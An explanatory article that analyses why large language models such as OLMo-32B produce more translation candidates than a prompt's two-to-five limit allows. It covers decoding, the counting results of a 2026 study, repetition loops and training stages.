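# When language models give more translations than asked: ignored count limits, surplus candidates and how they are counted

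## Background: asking a language model for several translations

Machine translation systems have usually produced one translation per sentence. Large language models, programs that write text in reply to a written request (the prompt), can give several translations of the same sentence in one reply, and the user can set a limit on how many, for instance between two and five. Some models exceed the limit, and many of the extra translations are poor. When Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, set that range for six models translating into 54 languages, one model averaged more than sixteen translations per reply.

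A candidate is one of several translations offered for the same source text. A completion is everything a model writes in response to one prompt, and it may contain several candidates. The count limit is the number or range of candidates that the prompt allows. A surplus candidate is one that comes after the model has reached that limit.

### How a language model writes, and how it stops

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It reads the prompt and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. Writing stops when the software picks the token that marks the end of the reply, or when the text reaches a length limit set outside the model. In *Prompting LLMs*, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025) stopped their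 models at the end token or after 512 tokens, whichever came first. The procedure has no separate counter for translations, so a reply ends after the fifth translation only if the software picks the end token at that point.

There are two common rules for picking the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so in principle the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). For two tokens with scores 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the first token's chance approaches 100%, which is why researchers also write greedy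 decoding as temperature 0.

The probabilities depend on training. In the first and longest stage, a model learns only to continue ordinary text. Bawden and Yvon found in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023) that BLOOM, an open model trained this way, would translate a French sentence into English and then continue into Spanish, German and Italian until it reached the maximum length. They concluded that it had "a problem knowing when to stop generating", and they got much better scores by keeping only the first translation.

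Later training stages turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers by making each token of an example more probable, given everything before it. Instruction tuning is SFT on instructions paired with responses written by people or other models, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from an automatic check or from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual order as instruction tuning, then the reward model, then RL. Developers sometimes release versions of a model from between stages,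 which allowed Marmonier and colleagues to test Olmo-3-32B-Think beside the SFT version that preceded its RL training.

Many recent models write reasoning text before the answer. In translation, this text can contain trial renderings and remarks on word choice. It also makes replies longer. Marmonier and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens for replies with reasoning and 1,024 for replies without.

Models seem to have different problems depending on their stage of training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey translation systems in *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* and associate repetition and wrong-language output with models that have only been pretrained. Instruction-tuned models sometimes add unwanted material, such as a Latin-letter spelling next to a Chinese translation. The complaint about reasoning models is mostly their cost.

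### Why one sentence has several translations, and what they are for

The German sentence "ich bin sehr glücklich" can be translated as "I'm so happy", "I feel really joyful" or "I couldn't be happier" (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *GenTranslate*). The right choice depends on who is speaking and to whom, which often can't be determined from the source. Wang and colleagues call this property of having several valid translations multimodality, and conclude that a useful set of candidates should differ in wording while each keeps the meaning of the source. Multimodality has long made automatic evaluation difficult, because test sets rarely include more than a few of the translations that a competent reader would accept.

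The most obvious use for a set of candidates is to choose the best one. Javorský and colleagues needed translations within 10% of the source's length in characters, a requirement in film dubbing. They generated ten outputs per sentence, discarded those that missed the length range where possible, and picked among the rest by quality estimation, which scores a translation against its source without a human reference. Gemma 2 27B met the length rule on 43.5% of English–German test sentences with one output per sentence, and on 68.5% when choosing among ten.

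Another use is to merge the candidates. Hu and colleagues argue that keeping only the top candidate discards good wording in the others, so they trained a language model to read five candidates and write one new translation from them. The average BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human reference, rose from 27.1 to 30.1 on recorded speech translated from fifteen languages into English.

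Marmonier and colleagues wanted the candidates for a different reason, which was to see whether a language model's drafts become less literal as it revises them, as translation scholars have long held that a translator's do. They therefore needed a sequence of candidates, each a revision of the one before, rather than a set of unordered alternatives.

### Four ways to obtain candidates

Beam search is the traditional method for getting several translations. The software keeps the *N* most probable partial translations, extends each with possible next tokens, keeps the best *N* again and repeats until the translations are complete. Ordinary systems show only the top-ranked translation, but the other finished ones are available without further computation. Hu and colleagues got their five candidates this way, with *N* set to 5.

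In repeated sampling, the user runs the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0. Wang and colleagues drew ten candidates per sentence at a temperature of 0.5 from each of 22 systems and compared them with each system's greedy output. For most systems, the wording varied but the meaning barely changed. Two draws may also be identical. One remedy, used in a prompt in *G2* (2025), is to show the model its previous translations and ask for a new one that is "significantly different" but still accurate and fluent.

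With beam search or repeated sampling, the calling program sets the number of candidates through the beam width or the number of runs. The model cannot change that number, though the translations may be bad and any single completion may contain more text than the user wanted.

The remaining methods request all the candidates in one completion, so the number returned depends on the model. The simpler method is to ask for a list. For example, a prompt in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) requests five distinct meanings of a word with exactly three examples of each, in a fixed data format. A request for five translations of a sentence would have the same form. The advantage of a list over independent runs is that the model generates each item with the earlier ones in its context, so it has a chance to avoid repeating them.

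The other version, used by Marmonier and colleagues, asks for successive revisions. Their prompt gives the model an English segment and the document it comes from. It instructs the model to write a first translation between a pair of marker tags, briefly assess what could be better, write an improved translation between new tags, and continue "for a total of at least 2 and at most 5 translations". If the first translation was already optimal, later ones may be identical to it. No text should follow the last closing tag. A program then finds the tags in the completion and pulls out the text between them, a step called extraction.

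A chain requires more of the model than a list does. The model has to keep track of how many translations it has written while it alternates between translating and criticising, and the instruction to improve on the last version gives no natural stopping point, since almost any sentence can be revised again. Marmonier and colleagues tested only the chain, so it is an open question whether surplus candidates are more common there than in a plain list.

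The methods can also be combined. For French as spoken in France, the same authors sampled eight completions from each revision prompt. Eight completions with two to five translations each give 16 to 40 candidates for one English segment, all within the count limit. The total number of candidates is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of completions is also known.

### Scoring a candidate with MetricX-24

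Judging the quality of the extra candidates requires a score for each, and hundreds of thousands of translations are too many for human judges. The most important metric for this subject is MetricX-24. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, describe it as Google's entry in that year's translation metrics competition at WMT, the main annual machine translation conference. It is a model trained on human ratings from earlier years, first on overall scores for whole translations and then on a mixture that added MQM ratings, in which annotators mark individual errors and each error carries penalty points. The training data also included synthetic examples that the team created.

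The scale follows the penalty points, so 0 is best and 25 is worst, whereas on most scales a higher score is better. MetricX-24 can score a translation using the source text, a human reference translation or both. Scoring without the reference is called quality estimation.

Scores of zero are less common than one might expect. When Marmonier and colleagues scored professional human translations against versions edited by a second professional, the average was 3.0. Random samples from a small, older translation system averaged 15.3. For their analysis, they kept only candidates scoring below 5, a cut-off they chose after reading samples. All these scores are predictions of human ratings and share any weaknesses of the metric. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) presents Google's successor to the metric, so scores from the two versions should not be mixed without checking that they are comparable.

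### Three meanings of over-generation

Over-generation is output beyond what the prompt asked for, but researchers use the term for faults that have little in common.

Over-generation often means commentary around the translation, such as a polite preamble or an explanation of word choice afterwards. Javorský and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models went on writing after a line break in 99 to 100% of outputs unless the prompt restricted them to the translation. They took this as a sign of over-generation. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026), who work on commercial translation, also count refusals, such as an apology for not translating a sentence with swear words in it. Commentary is a nuisance for software that expects only a translation, but the translation itself may be sound.

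Over-generation can also mean added content inside the translation. Vasileva and Sim give an English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", which the model translates into Dutch with North Korea named as the country. The guess may well be correct, but the source doesn't name the country, and in some settings the addition would be politically awkward. This is hallucination in the usual sense, translated content with no basis in the source, and Vasileva and Sim chose over-generation as the wider term. Such additions don't change the number of candidates, and they are hard to spot because the sentence reads well.

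The sense that concerns count limits is extra candidates, which can be better than the translations before them. In one case from Javorský and colleagues, the model Qwen 2 72B had to translate a sentence beginning "Not surprisingly" into German and wrote the equivalent of "Surprisingly". It then added "However, a more accurate translation would be", followed by a second version that restored the negation. The second version was better, but it was a surplus candidate because the prompt called for one translation.

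In practice these senses overlap, and a published rate of over-generation may not show which of them was counted. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, examined the output of eight language models from a 2024 translation competition and grouped commentary and multiple translations under one heading. Of the outputs under that heading, 83% offered several translations, usually with hints about when each would fit. Most came from a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the main trigger was a short source text with too little context to decide between readings. Vasileva and Sim report a case that is even harder to classify, in which a model asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese repeated the fraction, explained that a numerical fraction needs no translation, and then supplied a Japanese version in case the user wanted one. They classified the whole output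 as detached from the source, though it could equally be counted as a comment with two candidates around it.

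## A test in 54 languages with a limit of five translations

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot published their study in May 2026. Their counts of translations per completion are the most direct evidence on whether models stay within a count limit, and the researchers distinguish extra candidates from commentary and invented content. They came across over-generation while collecting data on something else, and they describe it mainly in an appendix.

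### Why the study asked for revisions

The deliteralization hypothesis is the claim that translation drafts become less literal with revision. Testing it on people is laborious, because most drafts are lost unless researchers log keystrokes or ask translators to think aloud. When a language model writes several revisions in one completion, researchers can read all of them in the output.

Marmonier and colleagues scored each draft on an index from 0, the freest translation, to 1, the most literal. The index combines six automatic measures, some comparing the meaning of words and sentences and others comparing grammar. Professional human translations averaged 0.58. Third drafts from the model Gemma4-31B averaged 0.57 and fifth drafts 0.53, so the model ended up translating more freely than the professionals.

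OLMo-32B, the model with the most surplus candidates, showed a different pattern. In its greedy French completions, the index fell from 0.644 to 0.621 between the first and second candidates, then hardly moved through the fifth. The authors suggest that revision saturates quickly in the OLMo models. If so, OLMo-32B had little left to gain on this measure long before it stopped writing. The published index scores end at the fifth candidate, so they don't show whether literalness changed after that.

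### Texts, models and settings

The source texts came from WMT24++, a test set of English segments with professional translations. A segment can be a headline or a paragraph of several sentences, and the texts include news, social media posts, speech and literature. The authors used 960 segments and 54 target locales. A locale is a language as used in a particular region. Arabic, Chinese, French, Portuguese and Swahili each appear in two regional versions, so the locales cover 49 languages. With one prompt per segment and locale, each model wrote 960 × 54 = 51,840 completions.

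Anyone can download the six models. Gemma4-31B and the smaller Gemma4-E4B come from Google DeepMind, and Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba. OLMo-32B is the paper's short name for Olmo-3-32B-Think, from the research institute Ai2. OLMo-32B-SFT is the version of that model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first of the three training stages that Ai2 lists.

All six models wrote reasoning text before their answers, under greedy decoding and the 16,000-token cap. That cap is much too high to limit a model to five translations. If a candidate and its assessment together took 100 tokens, the cap would allow 160 candidates.

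The developers recommend other settings. For Olmo 3, Ai2 advises a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a maximum output of 32,768 tokens. (Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to the given value.) Ai2 used the same temperature and top-p in its own tests, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). Qwen recommends the same two values for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode and warns that greedy decoding can lead to "endless repetitions". NVIDIA, which hosts Gemma 4 31B, passes on a recommended temperature of 1.0 for that model.

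Greedy decoding therefore put all three model families outside their recommended range. The authors sampled the additional French completions, eight per segment, at a temperature of 1. This gave 7,680 completions per model, and they report results for every model except OLMo-32B.

### What the prompt asked for

Each prompt had two parts. The first was a general instruction placed before the request. It described the model as an expert translator who always follows format instructions exactly. It also specified that tagged translations should alternate with brief assessments, but gave no number.

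The second part was the request itself. In one example, the segment was the headline "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition". The prompt gave the headline, then the whole article with an arrow at the headline, then the headline again as a reminder, and told the model to translate only that segment. The instructions for the chain of revisions came last. They asked for two to five translations, each of which should "genuinely attempt to improve on the previous one". The authors referred only to quality and improvement, because asking for natural or idiomatic French would have pushed the models toward the effect the study was meant to measure.

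Some of these choices matter for the count. The limit appears once, in the same sentence as the instruction to continue. Every candidate has the same unnumbered tags, so the completion contains no running count unless the model writes one. A model also has to produce a second translation even when it has no improvements to make to the first. Two identical translations with a remark between them would fully meet the request.

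The appendix describes the task as a request for "multiple distinct translation candidates", but the prompt permits repeats, so the totals count all tagged translations, including duplicates. Some of OLMo-32B's output may be the same sentence repeated many times, and the total alone doesn't show how much.

Researchers can set the number of successive revisions in a program instead of leaving it to the model. The system in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) translates a document once and then asks for an improvement seven times, each time supplying the original request and only the latest translation. This always produces eight versions.

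### Candidates per completion

Four of the six models averaged about three translations. OLMo-32B-SFT averaged slightly more than the limit of five, and OLMo-32B averaged more than three times the limit.

| Model | Candidates, greedy decoding | Mean per completion | Surplus candidates, at least | Mean in sampled French completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 150,004 | 2.89 | 0 | 2.97 |
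| Qwen3-8B | 151,968 | 2.93 | 0 | 3.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 152,300 | 2.94 | 0 | 3.77 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 164,919 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.40 |
| OLMo-32B-SFT | 270,052 | 5.21 | 10,852 | 6.73 |
| OLMo-32B | 850,527 | 16.41 | 591,327 | not reported |

The surplus column follows from the totals. If completion *i* contains *n*ᵢ candidates, its surplus is *n*ᵢ − 5 when it goes over the limit and 0 otherwise. Across *C* completions containing *N* candidates in total, the surplus is at least *N* − 5*C*. OLMo-32B wrote 850,527 candidates in 51,840 completions. Five per completion would have been 259,200, so at least 591,327 candidates, or 69.5%, were over the limit.

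This is a minimum because it assumes that every completion used all five places. If one completion gives only two candidates, the others must contain three more surplus candidates to produce the same mean. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 4% for OLMo-32B-SFT, whose mean is close to five. For the other four models the minimum is zero, which is consistent with every completion staying within the limit but doesn't prove it.

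OLMo-32B wrote 49% of all the greedy candidates from one sixth of the completions. Four models averaged comfortably below the limit of five candidates per completion, and one averaged far above it. The reported overall mean of 5.42, which includes the sampled French completions, hides this difference and might wrongly suggest that models in general drift slightly past the limit.

All five models have higher means in the sampled completions, which are only in French, than in the greedy completions, which cover all 54 locales. The difference could therefore reflect language, temperature or both. A fair comparison would need the greedy mean for French alone.

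In French, at least 13,292 of the 51,692 candidates sampled from OLMo-32B-SFT, or 26%, were over the limit. French is one of the languages that this model translates relatively well, so its surplus is not confined to languages it can barely translate.

### Where the surplus sits

A mean of 16.41 translations could come from a model that writes about sixteen every time, or from one that usually writes a few and sometimes writes dozens. The paper's counts suggest that the OLMo models' behavior was more mixed than the paper implies when it says they "systematically ignored" the limit.

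The argument combines the totals for each model with a separate count of candidates by position in the completion. It assumes that the count by position covers only the greedy completions. Excluding 28,802 greedy candidates that the authors had flagged as too long leaves 1,710,968 candidates from the six models together.

Of these candidates, 972,120 are in positions one to five, and the other 738,848, or 43%, come after the fifth. If the count by position did include some sampled French completions, fewer than 972,120 of the greedy candidates would be in the first five positions, and the greedy surplus would be larger than 738,848.

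This is more than the previously calculated minimum of 602,179 for the two OLMo models combined. The difference may be because many OLMo completions stopped before five translations, in which case the long ones must have been longer, or because some of the surplus came from Gemma and Qwen.

The number of fifth candidates helps to decide between these explanations. At most 65,277 completions across all six models reached a fifth candidate. The two OLMo models wrote 103,680 completions, so even if all of those that reached a fifth candidate were theirs, at least 38,403 OLMo completions (37%) ended with four candidates or fewer.

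The completions that went past the limit were therefore long. All 738,848 candidates after the fifth belong to at most 65,277 completions, or 21% of the total. Completions that reached a fifth candidate had, on average, at least eleven more, for a total of at least sixteen. Some must have been much longer, since completions that stopped at exactly five add nothing to the surplus.

The count by position pools the models, so it doesn't show how many of the short completions came from OLMo-32B and how many from its SFT version. If every OLMo-32B completion reached five translations, only 13,437 of the SFT version's completions, about a quarter, could have done so, and its mean of 5.21 would come from many short completions and a few very long ones. It seems more likely that both models produced such a mixture. In that case, OLMo-32B's mean of 16.41 reflects a group of very long completions and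 describes a typical one poorly.

The mean of 16.41 candidates per completion could be far from the typical count. For example, if seven in ten completions held three candidates, the other three in ten would have to average about 48 to produce that mean. These proportions are invented, and the real ones are unknown. A histogram of candidates per completion for each model would show them.

A user who sends OLMo-32B one sentence may well get a reply within the limit, but someone who processes thousands should expect a smaller number of replies far over the limit to make up most of the text. A breakdown by locale would show whether these long replies cluster in certain languages, which the totals can't show.

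### What the counts leave open

Any number of translations from two to five was correct. A model could meet this limit by counting, or by tending to stop revising after two or three attempts. The means near three fit either explanation. A request for exactly four translations would be a stricter test, but the experiment didn't include one. It also didn't include other maximums, so it is unknown whether OLMo-32B would write fewer candidates under a limit of two, or more under a limit of ten.

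A mean near three doesn't prove that a model always stayed within five, either. If nine in ten completions held two candidates and the tenth held eleven, the mean would be 2.9, almost exactly that of Gemma4-31B. But the totals limit how common such cases can be. A completion that breaks the limit has at least six candidates, four more than the required minimum of two. If every completion met that minimum, at most 22% of Gemma4-31B's completions can have broken the limit. The ceiling for Gemma4-E4B is 30%, and the two Qwen models fall in between. The true shares are probably far lower, since these ceilings assume the most extreme divisions that the totals permit. The paper says that Gemma and Qwen "generally" followed the instruction, which is about as strong a claim as the published numbers support.

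Greedy decoding could also have inflated the counts. Always taking the most probable token can keep a model in a loop once it starts repeating itself, and a chain of revisions with identical tags gives it many chances to start. But greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation, because the two Qwen models averaged fewer than three candidates with it, even though their developer warns against using it, and OLMo-32B-SFT exceeded the limit under sampling too. It may still account for a good part of OLMo-32B's surplus. The authors report no sampled completions from that model, and nobody has published a count at its recommended temperature of 0.6.

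The 16,000-token cap, by contrast, may have lowered OLMo-32B's mean. The published counts don't separate completions that the model ended from those that the software cut off. If many of the model's longest completions reached the cap, its mean would have been even higher with the 32,768 tokens that its developer recommends.

It is also unclear whether all the tagged translations were part of OLMo-32B's final answers. *Ambient LLMs* (2026), which tests versions of Olmo 3 Think, reports that the model's standard prompt format starts every reply inside a block of reasoning text, which the model has to close before it gives its final answer. Marmonier and colleagues found candidates by searching for tags, and they don't state whether they removed the reasoning text first. If they left it in, and OLMo-32B had written tagged trial translations there, some of the 850,527 candidates were drafts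 and the surplus in its final answers was smaller. The Gemma and Qwen models also reasoned before answering and still averaged about three candidates, so either the authors removed the reasoning or those models rarely used tags in it. The study's single-translation task can't settle the question, because the authors counted at most one translation per segment there.

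## How a model keeps count and decides to stop

Marmonier and colleagues prompted the model to write nothing after its last closing tag. So after each closing tag, the model either ends the reply with its next token or starts another assessment, which in this format leads to another translation.

For a reply to end by the fifth candidate, the model's internal calculations must reflect both how many candidates the text already contains and the limit, which lies further back with each new candidate. They must then make the end token more probable than continuing, even though more text followed every earlier closing tag. A failure at any of these steps produces surplus candidates, so the size of the surplus alone doesn't show which step failed.

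### A fixed chance of stopping

In the simplest model, the reply ends with the same probability *p* after every candidate. The probability of exactly *k* further candidates is then (1 − *p*)ᵏ × *p*, and the expected number is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 1 at *p* = 0.5, 9 at 0.1 and 19 at 0.05. The expected number is most sensitive to *p* when *p* is small. Lowering *p* from 0.10 to 0.05 adds ten candidates, while lowering it from 0.50 to 0.45 adds about 0.2.

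A model that obeyed the limit would not have a fixed *p*, because its chance of stopping would have to reach 100% by the fifth candidate. The pooled counts from the translation test look very different. Of the completions that reached a second candidate, about 16% stopped there. The share was 54% after the third candidate and 40% after the fourth. From the fifth candidate on, it averaged only 8% per candidate. (These shares are approximate, since the counts leave out candidates that the authors flagged as too long.)

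A single *p* for all six models can't produce a stopping rate that rises and then falls. The fall could occur without any model changing its behavior partway through, because most completions with a high chance of stopping have ended by the fifth candidate, and those that remain mainly have a low chance.

Giving each model its own *p* works much better. With a fixed *p* the mean number of candidates is 1/*p*, so OLMo-32B's mean of 16.41 implies a stopping rate of 6%, and OLMo-32B-SFT's mean of 5.21 implies 19%. At those rates, the two models together would write about 62,400 fifth candidates and 714,000 later ones. The published counts for all six models are 65,277 and 738,848. The totals therefore fit a steady 6% for OLMo-32B quite well, and they don't prove that it had a separate group of runaway completions. (Under greedy decoding, *p* describes how completions vary between source texts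 and languages, not between repeated runs.)

The case for a mixture depends on how long the longest completions are. Suppose seven in ten completions stop at three candidates, and the rest continue with a 2.2% chance of stopping after each further candidate. The mean is again about 16.4, but 3.5% of completions have more than 100 candidates, compared with 0.2% under the steady rate of 6%. Very long completions are rare under a fixed *p* because the same share of the remaining completions stops after each candidate, whereas a mixture can include a group with a very low chance of stopping. If many OLMo-32B completions had a hundred candidates or more, the mixture would be the better description.

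A similar split has appeared in another long, repetitive task. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven models could copy 100, 300 or 500 long decimal numbers into a program. With 300 numbers, the median run of gpt-oss-20b contained 214 of them, but a quarter of its runs contained none, so the average of 53% describes neither group. The paper's explanation is that a language model has no loop counter and must work out its place in the list again at every token. However, the study didn't examine the models' internals, and it measured missing items, whereas the translation test had extra ones.

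### Counting the items in a list

A model might exceed the limit because it miscounts. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models lists of 3 to 15 items in brackets and asked how many items there were. The lists contained common English words, rare words, words in other languages or random strings. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts under greedy decoding.

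The researchers also looked for the count inside the models. For 520 lists of common words, they recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a token, just before it answered. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of those activations, to predict the true count, and tested it on lists not used in the fitting.

| Model | Correct answers | True count recovered by the probe |
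|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 96% |

The models made different mistakes. Two of the Qwen models and Gemma often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one, while Llama usually answered too low. OLMo 2 did worst. In the main test, it was right on every common-word list of three or five items, on about half of those with four, and on none with ten or more. Of its wrong answers, 95% were too low.

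Undercounting could produce surplus candidates, since a model that mistakes five candidates for four would add another. This could explain a sixth or seventh candidate, but the errors seem too small to explain a surplus of dozens. OLMo 2's most frequent wrong answers for common words were 11, 8 and 9, all above the limit of five. If a model mistook fifteen candidates for eleven, its count would still be far over the limit. The translation test also used Olmo 3, a later generation that may count better.

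The probe results suggest that the count is often present in the model but doesn't reach the answer. On the lists that OLMo 2 got wrong, the probe still recovered the true count 95% of the time. Ait Hou and colleagues cite other work from 2026 with similar findings for counting characters and repeated tokens. However, a successful probe shows only that the count is present, and the model may not use it in the same form. The signal also has a limited range. A probe fitted on lists of up to ten items in Qwen 2.5 32B predicted about ten for every longer list.

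Changing the models' internals to correct their answers had mixed results. The researchers reversed and halved the output of one late network component, which fixed 20 to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only about 6% in Gemma. Models that make the same counting error may therefore need different repairs. In a wider test on Qwen 2.5 32B, the same kind of change fixed 84 answers and broke 182.

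Prompting OLMo 2 to write out the items before giving the number was much simpler and worked better. It raised the model's accuracy on lists of ten to fifteen items from near zero to between 97 and 100%. Newer models may not need this help with short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted sequences of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion.

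Counting a given list is a different task from keeping count while writing. A given list is complete when the model reads it, its items are single words, and the model is prompted directly for the number. When a model writes a series of translations, the total changes with each candidate, and an item can be a whole paragraph, separated from the next by an assessment. The model isn't prompted for the count, which has to affect whether the reply ends rather than which digit the model prints. Ait Hou and colleagues exclude counting during generation from their study.

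The closest experiment is in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which includes two of the models from the translation test. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B read passages of about 10,000 tokens containing one to ten records of cities and scores. They were asked to list every record once, in order, with unnumbered bullets, and then state how many they had listed. Qwen3-8B did everything correctly on 297 of 300 passages and Gemma-4-E4B on 229. Qwen3-8B, at least, can evidently report the length of a short unnumbered list it has just written.

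But in that experiment the list ends when the passage has no more records, whereas a translation can always be revised again. Gemma-4-E4B's 71 failures could have come from a missing record or a wrong marker rather than a wrong total. Both models averaged about three candidates in the translation test, so the difference between their scores in the record experiment doesn't correspond to any obvious difference in how they handled the limit.

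### Writing a set number of items

Researchers have studied length limits mostly by asking for a number of words. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, asked ChatGPT to complete sentences with an exact number of additional words, from 2 to 10, ending in a given word. It produced the right number 41% of the time. GPT-2, a much smaller model, did so 64% of the time after training on the task. ChatGPT's success rate dropped from about 60% at five words to about 40% at six, and adding worked examples to the prompt made its overall result slightly worse.

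In the failed cases that Sun and colleagues checked, ChatGPT's text was always too short. Poor control over length can therefore lead to too little text, so a general weakness with numbers can't explain why the OLMo models went over the limit.

*From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) distinguished errors in counting units from errors in recognizing what a unit is. It had models count sequences at different intervals and subtracted the error that remained when they counted every unit. Models estimated length better when they counted explicitly at short intervals than when they gave one total for a whole text.

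*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) applied the same idea to writing. When the prompt required a visible countdown in the output, about 99% of the texts had exactly the requested length, far more than with an ordinary request. The countdown turns the count into text that the model can read back. The translation prompt used unnumbered tags, so the model had no written count to read.

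An upper limit is easier to meet than an exact number, because a reply can end early. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) gave eight models caps of 50 to 1,000 words, and every model's average reply was shorter than every cap. At the 1,000-word cap, the averages ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some individual replies may have gone over, but these models clearly didn't try to write up to the cap. Four of the six models in the translation test behaved similarly.

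A model can also respond to a requested number and still miss it. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write descriptions within set word ranges. The model kept to the range 85% of the time with its original instructions and 21% of the time with changed ones. With the changed instructions, it still wrote less for the shorter range (25 words on average) than for the longer one (42 words), but both averages were too high. The researchers changed the wording, ranges, images and other conditions together, so they couldn't identify what caused the drop.

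That result matters for the second step, taking the limit into account. Lowering the limit should shorten OLMo-32B's replies if the limit has some influence but too little, and should change nothing if it has none. The translation test used only one range, so it can't show which is true.

### How repetition continues itself

Language models learn from text in which patterns usually continue. After several lines of a table, for example, another line is likely. In a chain of revisions, each new candidate adds another example of a closing tag followed by more text, so the pattern may be stronger by the time the model reaches the limit and should stop.

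Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of stopping is 50% after the first candidate and halves with each candidate after that. Then 71% of completions eventually stop, nearly all of them by the fourth candidate, and the other 29% continue until something outside the model cuts them off. Normal and runaway completions can therefore come from the same rule, even if the source texts don't differ.

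A model in a loop either repeats the same translation and assessment or repeats only the format, with different wording each time.

Greedy decoding makes it harder to leave either kind of loop. Suppose that after a closing tag, the end token has a probability of 30% and continuing has 70%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would then produce 2.3 more candidates on average before the reply ends. At 0.6, the temperature that Ai2 recommends for Olmo 3, the end token's probability falls to about 20% and the average rises to 4.1. Greedy decoding continues every time as long as continuing is the more probable choice, even if it is only moderately more probable.

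In that situation, only the token cap ends the reply. A higher cap lets the loop add more surplus candidates to the total, but it doesn't cause the loop.

Models that write reasoning text are known to get stuck in loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models and found that looping was common at low temperatures. Larger models tended to loop less. Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, looped significantly even when the teacher rarely did. They attribute much of this to errors in learning, where what the model learned differs from what the training data called for.

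To see how such errors turn into loops, Pipis and colleagues trained models on an artificial graph-reasoning task. They found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, tend to make errors that are correlated over time. A model that makes a poor choice once is likely to make it again, so it keeps repeating the same few actions. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but the outputs were still much longer than necessary, so the researchers call temperature a stopgap.

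These findings don't predict which models exceeded the limit on translations. OLMo-32B wrote far more candidates than Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen3-8B is distilled and a quarter of the size, which should have put it at high risk. The surplus that OLMo-32B-SFT produced under sampling does fit the observation that outputs stay too long at high temperatures.

Avoiding repetition is a separate difficulty. *Attention Overflow* (Sileo, 2024) gave models lists with one item missing and asked them to supply it. At around 100 items, leading models of mid-2024 began to suggest items already in the list. Sileo also saw many repeats when asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 200 films released in 2022. Sileo proposes that this happens because a model has to compare each new suggestion with every earlier item at once. A very long chain of translations might also fill up with duplicates, but that would affect what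 the surplus contains more than whether it starts.

### Telling the causes apart

No one has shown which of these causes leads models to write too many translations. Marmonier and colleagues report how many candidates the models wrote but didn't test why. Miscounting, a limit with too little influence and a self-reinforcing pattern are all possible, and they could occur together.

Miscounting and repetition loops should produce different outputs, however. If miscounting were the main cause, most completions over the limit would have only a few extra candidates. A loop of exact repetition would produce long runs of identical translations, often ending at the token cap. Marmonier and colleagues are releasing their data and code, so other researchers could look for repeated translations without running the models again.

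A more direct test would record the probability of the end token after each closing tag. If that probability rose around the fifth candidate but stayed below the probability of continuing, the limit would be having some effect, but greedy decoding would keep that effect out of the output. If the probability fell steadily from the first candidate, the growing pattern would be the more likely cause. Repeating the test with numbered tags would show whether the models went over the limit because they had lost count.

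## How training and reasoning affect obedience to a count limit

On the same prompts, OLMo-32B-SFT averaged 5.21 candidates per completion and the finished OLMo-32B averaged 16.41. Marmonier and colleagues attribute the finished model's poorer translations to RL. This comparison doesn't show whether RL also caused the extra candidates, because the two versions differ in more than RL.

### The training between the two versions

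After pretraining, Ai2 trained the model with SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RL, as *Olmo 3* describes in detail. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The translation test didn't include the version that had been through DPO but not RL, so the rise from 5.21 to 16.41 could come from DPO, RL or both.

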